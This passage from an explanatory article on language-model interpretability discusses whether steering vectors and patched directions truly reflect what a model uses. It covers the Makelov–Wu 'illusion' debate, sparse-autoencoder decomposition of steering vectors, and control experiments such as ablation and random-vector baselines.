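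The third entry carries the input to the output. The first entry is "disconnected" because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is "dormant" because it would affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we take the activation for input 1, which is (1, 0, 1), and replace its component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from input 5. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected entry supplied the information about input 5, and the dormant entry changed the output, by a route that ordinary runs never use. This makes it look as if (1, 1, 0) carries the input when it does not.

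Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off just as John is giving someone a bottle of milk, the model favours "Mary" as the next word. They used gradient descent to find directions that carry the order of the two names, then patched them between prompts with opposite orders. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead in log-odds the patch removed, where 100% wipes it out:

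| Location of the direction | Whole direction | Without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the feed-forward part of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The effect of the residual-stream direction barely depends on its disconnected part, while the effect of the feed-forward direction depends on it heavily. Patching the entire feed-forward activation did even less, and slightly increased the lead, so patching one direction in that layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer.

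Steering vectors found by gradient descent are more prone to this problem than differences of means. In the copying network, the difference between the activations for inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which is nonzero in the disconnected first entry but zero in the dormant second entry. With gradient descent, an objective that depends only on the output does not penalise using the dormant entry, which has twice the third entry's effect on the output.

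### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction may well include a disconnected part. Their example is a direction that both sides consider genuine, (0, 0, 1) in the copying network. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

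That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to length 1 brings the output back to exactly 5. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the test too. This network's output depends only on 2b + c, so every direction that affects the output has the same remainder after rescaling. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones here, though it can in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

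The two teams largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that a direction in the residual stream worked well, changing about 70% of answers, while one in the feed-forward part changed only 4%. The teams disagree about what the 4% result means. Wu and colleagues interpret it as a failure to find anything, and note that a patch can halve a tiny lead without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, in effect, that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half the lead matters.

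Whether to call this an "illusion" is harder to settle. Wu and colleagues regard a dormant route as a real fact about the network, and the small network can be described in rotated coordinates where (1, 1, 0) is the natural carrier of the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components. They also find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components holds its own copy of the message. On either view, changing the output by steering along a direction does not establish that the model normally uses that direction.

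### Looking for the concept in a sparse autoencoder

Another way to test this is to check whether a steering vector matches an independently identified feature. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) did this for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four steering methods at five layers. It broke each steering vector down into sparse-autoencoder features and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was for at most 0.4% of the concepts, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods aligned with some features, mostly those for formatting and syntax.

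The autoencoders may be part of the problem. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested the same model with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. An autoencoder computes each feature's weight by taking a dot product with the activation, adding a fixed bias, and setting negative results to zero. The bias offsets components that nearly all activations share. A difference of means lacks these components because subtraction cancels them, but the autoencoder still adds the bias. The top feature for the corrigibility vector had a weight of 95.04, and the same feature had a weight of 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Lengthening the steering vector doesn't restore the shared components.

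Autoencoders also can't give features negative weights. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so their weights in the steering vector should be negative. The autoencoder gives them zero weight instead, and may give a positive weight to an irrelevant feature that points in the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder on the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results, which avoids both problems.

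A test that passes steering vectors through the autoencoder would therefore give low recovery even for vectors that represent their concepts perfectly. This can't explain why the gradient-trained vectors were nearly orthogonal to the concept features, since measuring an angle requires no bias and allows negative values. But the null-space example shows that a vector chosen only for its effect can be perpendicular to the one the model uses. Shukla's result is better evidence against reading concepts into gradient-trained vectors than against reading them into differences of means. A useful control would be to run a known feature's own direction through the same test and check whether the test recovers it.

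Other attempts had more success. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* chose the weights differently and found several abstract refusal features in Phi-3 Mini that together could steer the model. *Symbol concept dissociation in SAE steering* found that 11 of the 32 features most aligned with a steering direction for neuroticism were related to the concept, and that 32 features were enough to reproduce a steering effect. These results show that recovery is possible, but they cover too few traits, all hand-picked, to establish that it is common.

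### Steering without a readable answer

If a direction both represents a concept and controls it, decoding and steering should succeed together. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find cases where a model's activations contained the answer but steering failed. The opposite was more common. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming antonyms and capitals, in six models. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with 15 correct examples minus the average on prompts with 15 incorrect ones. To decode the answer, Nadaf used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to earlier layers, as in Billa's measure of accessibility. The table counts combinations of task and model:

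| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable at some layer | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable at any layer | 10 | 1 |

Steering "works" here if accuracy is above 10%, and an answer is "readable" if the correct token is among the ten most likely on more than 10% of prompts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 worked on capitals even though the answer was not readable. Accuracy reached as much as 88% with steering, but without it the correct token was among the ten most likely on at most 5.6% of prompts.

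However, the two scores are not equivalent. For most tasks, steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five tokens of the reply, while the lens score counts only one particular token. Even with steering, the lens gave the right capital on at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer. At the last layer, the lens output is the model's own prediction, so the large gap between the scores suggests that the answers often came later in the reply or began with a different token.

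Nadaf concludes that these vectors carry instructions rather than answers. Applying the lens to the vectors themselves produced meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense if the vector means "name the capital", which need not resemble "Paris". In that case, the result is evidence against the lens as a test of representation more than against the vector. The distinction between instructions and answers also helps explain why Billa's steering, which pushed towards a particular word, worked only in late layers, while Nadaf's vectors worked best between layers 2 and 8.

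Better decoders recover the answer in some of the unreadable cases. According to a later abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a lens with a learned correction for each layer succeeded in only one of 14 such cases. A small non-linear probe succeeded in five of ten, which suggests that the answer was present in those five in non-linear form. None of the decoders could read the other five.

### Tests that would strengthen the inference

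Vectors that steer identically can have different effects when ablated. In the three-entry example, the activation (1, 1, 1) gives both words a logit of 2. Ablating v = (2, 0, 0) lowers the first logit to 1, but ablating v − 2n = (0, −2, 2) changes nothing because the activation has no component along it. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* accordingly treats detecting a behaviour, steering it and removing it as three separate tests.

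But a dormant route can make ablation results misleading too. Ablating (1, 1, 0) in the copying network turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 2 · (−x/2) + x = 0. Ablating the third entry, which the network actually uses, also gives 0. The difference appears only when we ablate the first and second entries separately, which leaves the output at x in both cases.

**Held-out contexts** test whether the direction stays the same when the prompt's wording or format changes. Nadaf's vectors usually still worked when the wording changed, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Each vector could steer the model in its own format, so neither is the only direction for the concept.

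Steering is most revealing in contexts where the concept and the properties that usually accompany it do not occur together. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built vectors from correct answers minus wrong ones and applied them to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. Steering favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. The vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference, which is usually for the correct answer. Their probe results also suggest this. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained only to tell which of two wrong answers the model found more likely picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, almost as many as the best probe trained on pairs with large differences in probability (79%).

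Testing a steering vector on **unrelated behaviours** can show that its effect is cruder than its name suggests. A vector meant to repair faulty reasoning might just make the model answer "true" more often, which would raise the model's score wherever "true" is correct. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by steering the model on rules it already applies correctly, and finds that steering often creates a general bias towards one label.

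**Random-vector controls** show how much effect adding an arbitrary vector would have had. The random vectors should be as long as v and, ideally, vary in the same directions as real activations. One of Jacob G-W's commenters reported that random vectors matched to real activations in this way affected GPT-2 much more than uniformly random ones did. A steering vector that beats only uniformly random vectors may do so because it points where activations normally vary, regardless of the concept it came from.
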